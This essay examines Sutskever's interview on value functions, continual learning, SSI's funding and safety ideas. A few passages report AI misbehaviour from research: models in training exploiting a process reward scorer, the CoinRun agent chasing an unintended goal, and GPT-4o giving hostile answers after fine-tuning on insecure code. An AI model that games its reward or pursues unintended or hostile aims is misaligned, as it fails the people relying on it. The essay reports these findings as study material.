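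This works on average because useful steps turn up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so over enough attempts, training favors them. But a single attempt is a poor guide to which steps were useful. Wei and colleagues derive an upper limit on the noise in the policy gradient, and this limit rises in proportion to the number of steps. In DeepSeek's training, an attempt could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to 65,536, all sharing one score. The problem of working out which steps deserve credit or blame is called "credit assignment".

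### Judging an attempt before it ends

Sutskever's example of a better way was chess. A player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that the last move was bad, and probably some of the moves that led to it. A value function makes this kind of judgement for a model, "sometimes, not always". In practice it is usually a second network, called a critic, which learns to predict the final score from an unfinished attempt. Training can then give each step its own signal:

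δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

- s is the situation before the step, and s′ is the situation after it.
- V(s) is the critic's estimate of the final score if the model carries on from s in its usual way. When success scores 1 and failure 0, this is the estimated chance of success.
- r is any reward for the step itself. It is zero until the end if the grader scores only the solution.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes distant rewards count for less. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, note that researchers commonly set it to 1 for language models.
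- δ, the temporal-difference error, is how much better or worse things look after the step than they did before.

Suppose a model starts to fix a bug by rewriting a function, and the critic gives it a 0.6 chance of success. A thousand steps later, the model finds that the approach is a dead end because other programs depend on the old version, and the critic's estimate falls to 0.1. With γ at 1 and no reward yet, δ = 0 + 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. The model gets this negative signal immediately, before it has submitted anything.

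*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a real drop of this size. A model was looking for the point where two curves have parallel tangents. The critic scored its work 0.6 after a good start, then 0.1 after the model dismissed a valid solution.

The table shows two possible endings for the bug example, assuming that the estimate stayed at 0.6 until the dead end and that the simpler method subtracts an average score of 0.6.

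| Ending | One score for every step | Signal at the dead end | Total of all later signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never recovers and fails | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| The model tries another approach and succeeds | +0.4 | −0.5 | +0.9 |

In the second ending, the simpler method rewards the dead end along with everything else, so the model becomes more likely to repeat it. The value function discourages the dead end and rewards the recovery. Its signals still add up to −0.6 or +0.4, because each estimate is added once and subtracted once.

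Sutskever said the signal could go to the moment a thousand steps earlier when the model chose the path. The formula doesn't do that by itself, since the −0.5 falls on the step where the model discovers the problem. Training can get the signal to the earlier choice in two ways. As the critic sees more attempts, it can learn to lower its estimate as soon as a model chooses such a path. Or each step can receive a share of the signals that come after it, with the share multiplied by a factor λ for every step of distance. If λ is 0.999, a choice made 1,000 steps earlier gets 37% of the −0.5, but if λ is 0.99, it gets only 0.004%.

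### Why DeepSeek did without one

Patel cited DeepSeek's paper to object that it may be too hard to learn what an unfinished attempt is worth. *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, reports two failed efforts to guide a model before it finished its work.

The first used a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct. Automatic labelling might not be good enough, and human labelling was too slow to do at scale. A model in training also learns to exploit such a scorer by writing steps that score well but don't help solve the problem.

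The second attempt used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations and uses a value function to choose among them. It had worked for AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go. But text offers far more possible continuations than Go does. When the researchers limited how many the model explored, it could get stuck on mediocre solutions, and they couldn't train a value function accurate enough to keep improving the model. They said their failures didn't prove that either method was unworkable.

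A later revision of the paper also explains why the model was trained without an ordinary critic. A critic is usually about as large as the model it judges, so using one takes more computing power. A reasoning model also often revises what it has written, so the first half of an attempt may be a poor guide to the result. In the paper's comparison, a standard method with a critic did much worse than GRPO when a setting called λ was 0.95 but nearly as well when it was 1, so at least part of the problem was the choice of λ.

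"This sounds like such lack of faith in deep learning," Sutskever told Patel. He conceded that it might be difficult, but said there was "nothing deep learning can't do" and that he fully expected people to use value functions in future if they weren't already. He had worked on the subject before, co-authoring *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI paper in which a process reward model trained on human labels identified correct solutions better than a model trained only on final answers.

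His reply expresses confidence but gives no argument. The point about revision can still be answered, because a value function predicts an average outcome. If a model usually recovers from a certain mistake, the correct estimate after that mistake is not very low. Frequent revision makes the estimate harder to learn, but doesn't make it meaningless.

Shan and colleagues point out that exploitation is also less of a worry with a value function than with a process reward model. A process reward model adds points that a model can collect without solving the problem, while a value function only redistributes the final score. This protection is incomplete because, when λ is below 1, training relies partly on the critic's estimates of what comes next, and errors in those estimates can push the model in the wrong direction.

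### Getting critics to work

Most researchers still train language models without a critic. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey from June, describes this as the default for language models, although methods that learn a value function dominate elsewhere in RL. But several teams returned to critics in 2026 and found out why critics had so often failed.

Some of the causes were simple. Qi and colleagues noticed that ordinary critics can predict a chance of success below 0 or above 1, and that this alone could ruin a training run. They kept the predictions between 0 and 1 and trained the critic on actual final scores rather than on its own earlier predictions. They also stopped rescaling the signals in each batch, which had been turning tiny leftover errors into large updates. With one attempt per problem, their method matched or beat a group method that used 16 attempts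 per problem, for the same total number of attempts.

Other teams had to give the critic a head start or let it learn faster than the model. *T1* (2026), which trains agents for long command-line tasks, measures how well critics explain the differences between final scores. A perfect critic gets 1, and one that always predicts the average gets 0. In one set of runs the critic got −39, and doubling its learning rate relative to the model's raised that to 0.11. In *EasyPPO* (2026), rewards kept rising in runs where the critic's predictions improved.

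Shan and colleagues trained critics of between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters to judge the same model, and the large ones were hardly more accurate than the small ones. An ordinary critic scores an unfinished attempt in one pass through the network. Judging whether a half-finished proof will work may take more computation than one pass allows, however large the network is. So the researchers had critics write out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. These critics made smaller errors than ordinary ones at every size, and their errors shrank as the critics grew.

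That result fits Sutskever's view fairly well. Deep learning could do the job, but only with a new method, because scaling up the old one had achieved almost nothing. The practical gain was modest. With the new critic, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9%, compared with 50.2% for GRPO, and each round of training required about twice the resources it did with an ordinary critic. The new critic picked the most promising of eight ways to continue 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary critic and 12.5% for random guessing.

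Patel said that people already ask a language model to judge another model's work, and that one could call this a value function. But when Shan and colleagues asked GPT-5, in the same experiments, to predict how often a smaller model would succeed, its average squared error was 0.129, while a much weaker model trained for the purpose got down to 0.051. GPT-5 may well have judged the mathematics correctly, but a value function also has to account for which model will finish the work, much as a grandmaster can win from a chess position that a beginner would lose.

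### "Just more slowly"

Sutskever qualified the value function's importance, telling Patel that a model could learn the same things without one, "just more slowly". He wanted to keep the value function separate from poor generalization, which he considered more fundamental. The Decoder's summary conflated the two when it suggested that people may generalize better because emotions serve as their value function.

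Theory gives him some support. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that learning from final results is statistically no harder than learning from feedback on every step, apart from a factor that grows as some power of the number of steps. The proof assumes that the training data cover the relevant situations well enough.

That factor can still be large. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that a learner with a correct label on every step needs 6.7 times fewer examples for a 20-step solution, and 21.7 times fewer for a 100-step one. But labeling every step of the 20-step solutions still takes about three times as many labels in total as labeling only the answers. A critic doesn't need these step labels because it produces its own estimates, but they are less reliable than correct labels.

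Wei and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether training without a critic works "just more slowly." Over more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, they compared training with and without a critic while varying the number of attempts used for each update. The critic generally helped when there were few attempts. In mathematics, GRPO, which has no critic, had caught up by the time each update used 256 to 1,024 attempts, depending on how the critic was set up. In longer command-line tasks, it caught up only at 2,048, the largest number they tried, and they could do only one run per setting. Once the two methods performed equally well, GRPO needed less compute.

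More attempts can therefore replace a value function, as Sutskever said, though longer tasks need more of them. But in a simulated running task of 200 steps, two of the three versions with a critic were still ahead at 65,536 attempts per update. Wei and colleagues also found that training that relied too heavily on its critic could do worse than GRPO, so a poor value function can harm training, not just fail to speed it up.

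Learning more slowly matters little when a computer can run thousands of attempts overnight, but it matters much more for a model learning to run a clinical trial or manage a factory. Each attempt there takes months, and a failure does real damage. A method that needs a thousand times as many attempts is useless in practice for such work, even if it would eventually succeed.

### The man who lost his emotions

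Emotions came up while Sutskever was comparing pretraining with evolution. He recalled reading about a man who had lost his emotional processing through "a stroke or an accident". The man was still articulate, could solve little puzzles and seemed fine on tests. But he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

Sutskever didn't name the patient, but the story resembles that of "Elliot", whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio described in his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*. After surgeons removed a brain tumour, Elliot had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. He still did well on intelligence tests, but he lost his job, put his savings into a business that failed, and could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some documents. In one test he thought of many sensible ways to handle a social problem, then remarked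 that he still wouldn't know what to do. Sutskever described a stroke rather than a tumour, and trouble choosing socks rather than sorting documents, so he may have been thinking of another patient or of a retelling.

Like Elliot, people with damage to this region typically keep average intelligence and memory but make everyday decisions that go against their long-term interests, according to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*.

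Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis. *Decision Making Profile of Positive and Negative Anticipatory Skin Conductance Responders* describes it as the idea that good and bad experiences leave traces in the form of bodily reactions, such as a faster heartbeat or sweatier skin. When a similar choice comes up, the reaction returns and steers the person towards or away from it. These reactions matter most when nobody can know the result in advance. A feeling that warns of a bad result before it happens serves much the same purpose as V(s).

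### A game with four decks

The main evidence comes from a card game called the Iowa gambling task. A player starts with $2,000 and picks 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks, without being told how the decks differ. Each card from decks A and B pays $100, but occasional penalties lead to a net loss of $250 over ten cards. Each card from decks C and D pays only $50, but the penalties are smaller, so ten cards bring a net gain of $250.

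In the original studies, healthy players gradually shifted to the good decks, while patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing the bad ones. The healthy players also began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, but the patients didn't. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* quotes Damasio as writing that healthy brains were "gradually learning to predict a bad outcome" before the card turned over.

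Critics have attacked nearly every part of this, and *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* lists several of their objections. Players may work out which decks are better without help from their feelings. In 2004 the psychologists Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players closely during the game and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better. It is also unclear whether the bodily reaction comes before the decision or results from it.

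The patients may be slow to revise an estimate rather than unable to feel one. The bad decks pay well at the start of the game, so a player has to give up an early preference for them. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards in 2005 so that the bad decks' losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people.

Even healthy players aren't reliably good at the game. Deck B wins nine times in ten, but its occasional losses add up to more than its winnings. *Immediate gain is long-term loss* cites a growing number of studies in which normal players prefer this deck, including one co-written by Antoine Bechara, who helped to devise the task. They seem to notice how often they win more than how much they lose. This fits poorly with Sutskever's description of the human value function as "very, very robust", with a few exceptions around addiction.

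Defenders reply that none of these objections is fatal and that brain scans and drug studies also support the hypothesis. They add that Damasio never claimed the markers had to be unconscious or replace reasoning. New studies still build on the hypothesis. *Bittersweet memories and somatic marker hypothesis*, for example, links the way people recall emotions to better long-term choices. It is fairly certain that damage to this region harms people's decisions without affecting their test results, but much less certain that it does so by cutting off bodily feelings.

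### Does AI need something similar?

Sutskever suggested that emotions adjust the human value function in some important way that evolution has hardcoded, and that people may need this to be effective. He didn't say that an AI must have emotions. When Patel asked whether a value function might come from pretraining anyway, he answered that it could, but that this was "not 100% obvious".

There is now some evidence that language models may contain something like a value function. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu and Yuksekgonul (2026) found small groups of units whose activity predicts how well an attempt will turn out. Other units track δ, the change in that prediction from one step to the next. They call this second group dopamine neurons, because dopamine cells in the brain also signal the difference between expected and actual reward. This parallel links brains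 to value functions more firmly than Elliot's case does. Still, a model can contain such a signal and make little use of it when deciding what to do.

Elliot's symptoms also don't closely match those of language models. A model doesn't get stuck on a choice as Elliot did with his socks, because it always produces a next token. The nearest counterpart is overthinking. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model still sometimes reasons at great length about a simple question. More often, models continue with a poor approach when a person would have become uneasy.

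That unease points to a difference between a critic and what Sutskever admired in people. As Qi and colleagues note, engineers use the critic only in training and then discard it. A learner driver can sense that a turn is going badly while she is driving, even on a street she has never seen, and learn from it on the spot. An AI with that kind of value function would have to keep it after release and rely on it in unfamiliar situations, so the critics of 2026 are at best a first step towards one.

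Patel was struck that emotions are so useful despite being rather simple. Sutskever said there is a trade-off in which complex things can be very useful, but simple things are useful in a very broad range of situations. Our emotions come mostly from our mammal ancestors, with a little fine-tuning since, and he thinks they still serve us in a very different world because they are simple. He gave hunger as an exception, since it is a poor guide when food is plentiful.

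Hunger is a larger exception than he made it sound, since overeating is now one of the main causes of ill health in rich countries. Food companies have learned to make products that trigger hunger, much as a model in training learns to exploit a scorer. A simple, fixed value function might keep working well as the world changes and still fail once something starts optimizing against it.

Knowing when to have a feeling is often complicated, even though the feeling itself may be simple. To feel embarrassed at the right moment, for example, a person has to understand what everyone else is thinking. Shan and colleagues' critic had the same difficulty on a small scale. It output only a whole number from 0 to 10, but it had to reason through the mathematics to get that number right.

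## What did he want to build, and what has his company done since?

Sutskever wanted to build a system that learns jobs after its release, as a person does, instead of one that knows them all from the start. He told Patel that Safe Superintelligence (SSI) might or might not release something before it had such a system. He thought the company had enough compute to find out whether its ideas worked, but wouldn't say what they were. Eight months later the chip maker Nvidia invested in SSI and agreed to give it access to enough hardware to increase its compute about tenfold. In August 2026 there were reports that SSI was about to launch its first model, but as of early December it had not released a model, a product or a research paper.

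### A learner instead of a finished mind

Sutskever thinks the terms "AGI" and "pretraining" have shaped everyone's thinking about AI. In his account, people started talking about artificial general intelligence as a reaction to narrow AI. A chess program could beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but couldn't do anything else, so people asked for an AI that could do everything. Pretraining then seemed like a way to build one, because more of it makes a model better at nearly every task.

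He said that the two ideas together "overshot the target" because they describe a system that arrives already able to do every job. People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and they make up for it with continual learning. He concluded that a human being is not an AGI by the usual standard.

His history is about right, since the researchers who popularized the term "AGI" in the 2000s did contrast it with narrow AI. His objection is strongest against definitions like the one in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a standard no individual could meet. The objection is weaker against researchers such as François Chollet, who already define intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

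Sutskever would instead build "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would know very little when released. Someone would tell it to be a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn the job. Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can learn every job rather than one that can already do them all, and Sutskever said yes. "Superintelligent" therefore describes how well the system learns, and a test on release day would measure little of that ability.

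Suppose a conventional model handles 70% of an insurer's claims correctly from the first day and never improves, while a learner starts at 20% and gains five percentage points a week. The learner would be far behind in benchmark scores published at release, but it would catch up after ten weeks and then move ahead if it kept improving.

The insurer would also have to get through those ten weeks. Sutskever accepted that release would involve trial and error, but he didn't discuss who would pay for the mistakes. In hospitals, senior doctors check junior doctors' work, and an AI learning medicine would need similar supervision. A customer who can buy a good enough finished model may not want to train even a talented beginner.

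### Why a released model doesn't learn

The model's weights were fixed, so the programmer whose function crashed on an empty list had to remind it every day that her firm wants "no data" in that case. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, current models have superhuman memory in both their weights and their prompts, "yet no pathway connects them".

Continuing to train the model on each day's work, the obvious remedy, tends to destroy what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the publication Transformer, researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and some evidence suggests it is worse in larger language models.

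A network with only two weights is enough to show how it happens:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

- y is how strongly the network favours reporting an error, from 0 to 1.
- x₁ is 1 if the list is empty.
- x₂ is 1 if the code belongs to the programmer's firm.
- w₁ and w₂ are the weights, which start at 1 and 0.

At first the network reports an error for every empty list, which is right everywhere except at this firm, where y should be 0. Both inputs are 1 in the firm's example, so training on it lowers both weights equally, until they reach 0.5 and −0.5. The network now gives the right answer for the firm. But for an empty list anywhere else, y has fallen from 1 to 0.5, so training has partly undone the general rule. Weights of 1 and −1 would satisfy both rules, but training on the new example alone won't produce them.

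If engineers mix the old example in with the new one, training does reach 1 and −1. This is a standard remedy, but it requires keeping old data and training on it again. Chan presents another possibility in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at a 2026 machine learning conference. A model that can work out its task from the prompt may be able to direct the change at the right weights, which in the small network would mean changing only w₂.

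A method that needs less computation, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has about 67 million weights. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices. At a typical width of 16, they have 262,144 weights together, or 0.4% as many. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook. The notes work for changing a recipe, but turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of them.

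Larger changes also raise costs. A chip that generates text repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory, and a company keeps this cheap by serving many customers from the same weights at once. Patel estimates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a model like DeepSeek's V3 runs efficiently only when it produces more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A large firm might have enough employees and agents to use its own copy efficiently, but one person with a private set of weights might need over 100 times as much compute for each answer. So even if researchers solve forgetting, a model that learns separately from each user could be too expensive for most users.

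### Are written notes enough?

Many AI products save notes between sessions or search a store of documents. Patel doesn't think that will be enough for AI to do whole jobs. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each student tries it, then adds to the notes passed down the line. He argues that no matter how long the line is, the notes would never let the next student play well at the first attempt.

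Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who takes the opposite view. He thinks companies can get something indistinguishable from the way people learn just by continuing to scale their systems. Some of the 2026 evidence supports him. GPT-6 Astra got far in the ARC-AGI-3 games using only its own notes, and a coding agent can read a firm's rules from a file every morning.

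The answer probably depends on the job. Rules for a puzzle or a codebase can be written down, and a model that has already learned to program can use them immediately. The saxophone students can't use their notes because they lack the skill that the notes refer to. It is unclear how often Sutskever's 15-year-old would have the same problem when learning medicine or management.

### Changing the weights as the model reads

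One published approach, called test-time training, lets a model keep training while someone is using it. After reading each stretch of text, the model adjusts its weights by the same kind of step as in pretraining:

W ← W − η∇ℓ(W)

W stands for the weights that may change, ℓ is the loss on the text just read, ∇ℓ(W) is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. If a contract keeps using a word in an unusual sense, the model predicts that usage badly at first, and the updates raise the probability it gives that sense in the rest of the document.

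Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues tested this in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (December 2025). A standard transformer compares each new token with every earlier one, so it slows down as a text gets longer. Their model compared each new token with only a limited stretch of recent text and relied on its changing weights for everything before that. During training, the team searched for starting weights from which such updates work well.

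With 3 billion parameters, the model benefited from longer texts as much as a standard transformer did, and it was 2.7 times faster on texts of 128,000 tokens. But it was much worse at finding one exact detail in a long text. It retained the general content but lost particulars, much as a person does after reading a long book.

This is still some way from learning a job. The researchers measured how well the model predicted text, and they reset it to its original weights for each new document, so they didn't have to deal with what it might forget over a year.

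Google has tried to make such learning last. Its Titans design adds a small memory network that updates its weights when something surprising happens, while the main network stays frozen. In November 2025 Google introduced HOPE, a model in which some layers change quickly to take in new information and others change slowly to preserve the old. The publication Transformer reports that HOPE beat standard transformer models on several benchmarks.

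Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that this was not a breakthrough and that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Google didn't test whether HOPE could learn new skills in real settings, and its largest version had only 1.3 billion parameters. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, also doubted that the method was enough. Liu's standard is close to Sutskever's. A system would have to gather its own training data from its experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve and add new knowledge without losing the old.

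Some people at the leading companies expected faster progress. Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In August of that year, Patel still described it as a future development.

### The straight shot becomes a "maybe"

In 2024, SSI's founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", as Fortune quoted them. In November 2025, Sutskever answered "Maybe" when Patel asked whether the plan was still to go straight for superintelligence.

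He said the plan would let SSI avoid the market's "rat race", which forces difficult trade-offs on companies, and concentrate on research until it was ready to come out. But he said that timelines might turn out to be long, which would be a practical reason to change course. He also saw a lot of value in putting the best AI out where people can see it, because reading an essay about a powerful AI doesn't compare with watching one do things. He connected this argument with safety.

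He added that even with a straight shot, "gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan," and the only question was what to release first. SSI would skip the weaker products that other companies sell, but it would release its own system gradually rather than keep it hidden until it was finished and then hand it to everyone.

The idea of a learner makes a long wait harder to justify, though, because a system that gets most of its skill from work after release loses a month of experience for every month it stays in the laboratory. Patel makes this point about Anthropic, which used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it publicly in June. If Mythos had been able to learn from its users, the company would have given up four months of learning, and a rival with a slightly worse model could have used the time to catch up. SSI could let its system practise privately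 with a few partners, but it has only about 50 employees and no customers.

Patel also asked how SSI would make money. Sutskever said that the company was just focusing on research and that the answer would "reveal itself". Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) relays an estimate that some of SSI's backers were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. If so, SSI has come under pressure from its investors even though the straight shot has spared it pressure from the market.

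### How much compute does a new idea need?

Patel doubted that SSI could compete with companies that had far more hardware. He asked how SSI would know which idea was the next transformer if it had 50 of them.

Sutskever began his answer by noting that AlexNet needed two graphics chips and the transformer no more than 64. He also mentioned ResNet, an image-recognition network from 2015, and said that the reasoning work behind o1 was "not the most compute-heavy thing in the world". He concluded that research needs some compute but not obviously the largest amount ever, though he agreed that having much more helps a company trying to build the very best system.

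These examples show that an important idea can start small, but they all worked at that scale. GPT-3, whose paper Sutskever co-authored, is a counterexample. Its ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt was much weaker in the smaller versions than in the largest, which had 175 billion parameters. If better ways of learning also work much less well at small scale, a laboratory with little compute might test the right idea and discard it.

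Sutskever said that SSI had raised $3 billion and that other companies had raised much more, but that they spend a lot of it on inference, which means running models for customers. They also need engineers and salespeople for their products, and some of their researchers have to work on product features. Once all this is subtracted, he said, the difference in what remains for research "becomes a lot smaller".

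Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, not counting inference. That was more in one year than SSI had raised since it was founded. Sutskever answered that what matters is how a company uses its compute, and that the larger companies divide theirs among more projects and more kinds of data.

A rough calculation shows how widely OpenAI would have to divide its budget for this last argument to hold. If SSI spent its $3 billion evenly over three years, all on research, it would have $1 billion a year. OpenAI would have to split its budget evenly among at least six lines of research before SSI had more for its single one. That is possible, since a large laboratory works on images, speech, agents and much else. But OpenAI can move money to whichever line looks promising, while SSI has little in reserve if its own fails.

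Sutskever claimed only that SSI had enough compute to test its ideas, or, as he put it, "to convince ourselves and anyone else, that what we are doing is correct".

### Ideas he wouldn't discuss

Outsiders couldn't judge that claim because SSI had published nothing. Sutskever declined to tell Patel how models might learn as people do, saying that "we live in a world where not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

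Several commentators noted the secrecy. The Decoder reported it as a refusal, and *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* remarks that little is known about SSI beyond the money it has raised. Nearly a year later, *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch, called SSI mysterious and hard to forecast. Among the new start-ups, it still rated SSI the most credible challenger to the leading laboratories, though it acknowledged that SSI had the least to show.

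SSI has an obvious commercial reason to keep its ideas secret. They are nearly all it has, and rivals with much more compute could test a published idea faster than SSI could. Sutskever believes that even showing a system without explaining it would help them. Once a company releases a system that learns like a person, he said, the others won't know how it works but will know that "something different is possible, and that is information".

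But his argument about compute relied on the history of AlexNet, ResNet and the transformer, whose teams all published their work. Other groups then tried it on larger machines, corrected it and built on it. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it for GPT-1 the following year. A company that keeps its ideas secret has to do all of that testing itself, so it needs more compute than the inventors of the transformer did.

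His critics can also fairly say that ideas he keeps secret can't count as evidence. Sutskever may know of a principle that would make models learn like people, or may have a promising guess. He was fairly modest about this, describing SSI as an attempt to investigate some ideas and "see if they are indeed promising or not".

### Nvidia's investment

SSI's first major announcement after the interview came on 27 July 2026, when NVIDIA (2026) said it had invested in the company and formed a long-term partnership with it. SSI will get access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of AI hardware, which is meant to increase SSI's compute "by an order of magnitude". The two companies will also work together on Nvidia's current and future systems.

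Nvidia said it had made the deal after obtaining "rare access" to SSI's research. Sutskever said that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up" and that Nvidia's hardware would make it possible to do so. Neither company described the research. In the announcement, SSI still described itself first as a "straight-shot" laboratory with one product, so it had not officially changed its plan, despite Sutskever's "maybe" in the interview.

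The companies did not disclose the sum. *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* (it-daily, 2026) puts it at roughly $5 billion, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, which relied on people familiar with the deal. The article also reports that SSI plans to reach the tenfold increase in compute within twelve months. SSI hasn't said how much compute it had before, so outsiders can't work out how much it will have.

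The $5 billion investment is larger than everything SSI had raised before. It brings the total to about $8 billion when added to the earlier rounds of $1 billion and $2 billion, although SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts the total at more than $7 billion. News reports in July still gave a valuation of $32 billion, but that figure dates from 2025 and no newer one is public.

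Nvidia's decision to invest is the best outside evidence that SSI's research is promising, because Nvidia's engineers presumably understood what they were shown. But it is weak evidence. According to Globes, SSI will probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors, so Nvidia could recover much of its money even if the research fails.

### The model that didn't appear

In August several people suggested that SSI's first model was close, but SSI itself announced nothing.

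The most specific remark came from Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management has a stake in SSI. He said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* early in the month that SSI planned to release its first model in August. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just got access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese report published the next day, linked his post to SSI because Andreessen Horowitz has invested in SSI. But Casado didn't name the model, and his firm has invested in many AI companies.

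Both men work for firms that gain if SSI's value rises. Andreessen Horowitz had also made a public case for this kind of technology in April. *Why We Need Continual Learning* (Aubakirova and Bornstein, 2026) compared language models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos notes on his body. Casado's remark may still be true, but outsiders can't try the model and can learn little about it from an investor's enthusiasm.

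The claim that the model updates its own weights came from less certain sources. Andrew Curran, who follows AI news, passed on what he called unverified rumours that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Globes cited unnamed experts who said SSI's model could update its weights in real time while reading a document. The experts also believed SSI had found a way to do this without the model losing information or its safety training.

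Globes also quoted a post by a University of Toronto researcher who had tried a model from an unnamed company and was amazed that it knew everything the researcher had written in the last 15 years. This doesn't show that the model was learning, because a conventional model with frozen weights could do much the same by searching a user's old files. A better test would be to delete the files, wait a month and ask the model to do a job that depends on what it had read.

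The previous December, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues had published a model that updates its weights while reading, so that alone wouldn't be new. It would be new for a large model to keep what it learns for months, get better at its work and not forget what it already knew. None of the reports described a test of that.

August ended without a launch. In October FutureSearch put the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in the rest of 2026 at 8%, down from 38% in August. For the first thing that SSI shows the public by the end of 2028, it gave these probabilities:

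| First public result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing by the end of 2028 | 42% |
| A research paper or demonstration | 30% |
| A model that developers can use online | 21% |
| A product for businesses | 4% |
| A consumer product | 3% |

These are judgements based mainly on SSI's long silence. FutureSearch says it did not go lower partly because Sutskever had recently softened his position on releases, but it misdates his interview with Patel to July 2026. The interview took place in November 2025, so his remarks are not a fresh sign that a release is near.

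### Did asking for more compute contradict the interview?

Sutskever has since made what he called a "big bet" on Nvidia's hardware, which may look like a change of mind to someone who remembers only the headline about the end of scaling. He had told Patel that SSI had enough compute to prove its ideas, and he had doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform AI.

Buying more compute is consistent with his argument. His doubts were about scaling the current recipe, and he said the new age of research would have "big computers". He also said that building the best possible system with an idea takes much more compute than showing that the idea works. If SSI's small experiments succeeded, buying more compute was the natural next step, as it was for the companies that scaled up the transformer.

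The amount Nvidia reportedly invested in SSI also makes more sense if SSI trains models differently. Under the Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute would cut the part of the loss that training can remove by only about 30%. The investment is about what OpenAI was estimated to spend on experiments in a year, and OpenAI would still have money for everything else. SSI would have little hope of overtaking the leading companies with the same method and less hardware.

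SSI's small-scale experiments may instead have been inconclusive, a less flattering explanation that fits the same facts. If so, Patel was right that SSI needed more compute to tell a good idea from a brittle one. SSI is unlikely to have told investors this, and Sutskever's phrase "worthy of scaling up" could describe either situation. Results from before the tenfold increase could show which explanation is right, for example if a small model learned a new skill from far fewer examples than a conventional model of the same size. SSI could publish such a comparison without explaining how the model works.

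## How did he think superintelligence could be made safe?

Sutskever had several ideas for making superintelligence safe but no finished plan. He told Patel that "the whole problem is the power". He spoke mostly about what all AI companies should do rather than about SSI. When Patel asked what SSI would do differently, Sutskever named its technical approach, which he had already declined to describe.

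Sutskever's goal was for the first real superintelligence to be aligned, to be democratic, to "somehow care for sentient life" and for people, or some combination of these. He expected other companies to settle on the same goal as AI grew more powerful. He was much more tentative about how to reach it.

### Would better generalization bring better aims?

Sutskever connected alignment with poor generalization, which he considers the most fundamental weakness of today's models. He said that a model's ability to learn human values and its ability to pursue them are both fragile, and he asked whether both were cases of unreliable generalization. He thought nobody could yet say what would happen if models generalized much better.

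An experiment from 2022 shows the kind of failure he had in mind. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, always placing the coin at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the right-hand end, still dodging obstacles. Its skill carried over to the new levels, but it pursued a goal they hadn't intended.

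A person would probably have gone for the coin, which supports Sutskever. But the training gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin, because getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same score in every level it had played. People choose correctly because they know that game designers put coins there for players to collect. A learner with enough knowledge of what people usually want could make the same guess.

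A system can understand what people want without sharing their aims. A con artist can work out a stranger's hopes and fears from a short conversation and use that knowledge to rob him. An AI that generalized as well as a person would understand our values better and make fewer mistakes when it tried to follow them, but whether it tried would still depend on the aims its training had given it.

Good generalization could also spread a bad aim from one task to others. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security holes without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to programming. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The model had apparently learned something about intentions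 from the code and applied it far beyond programming.

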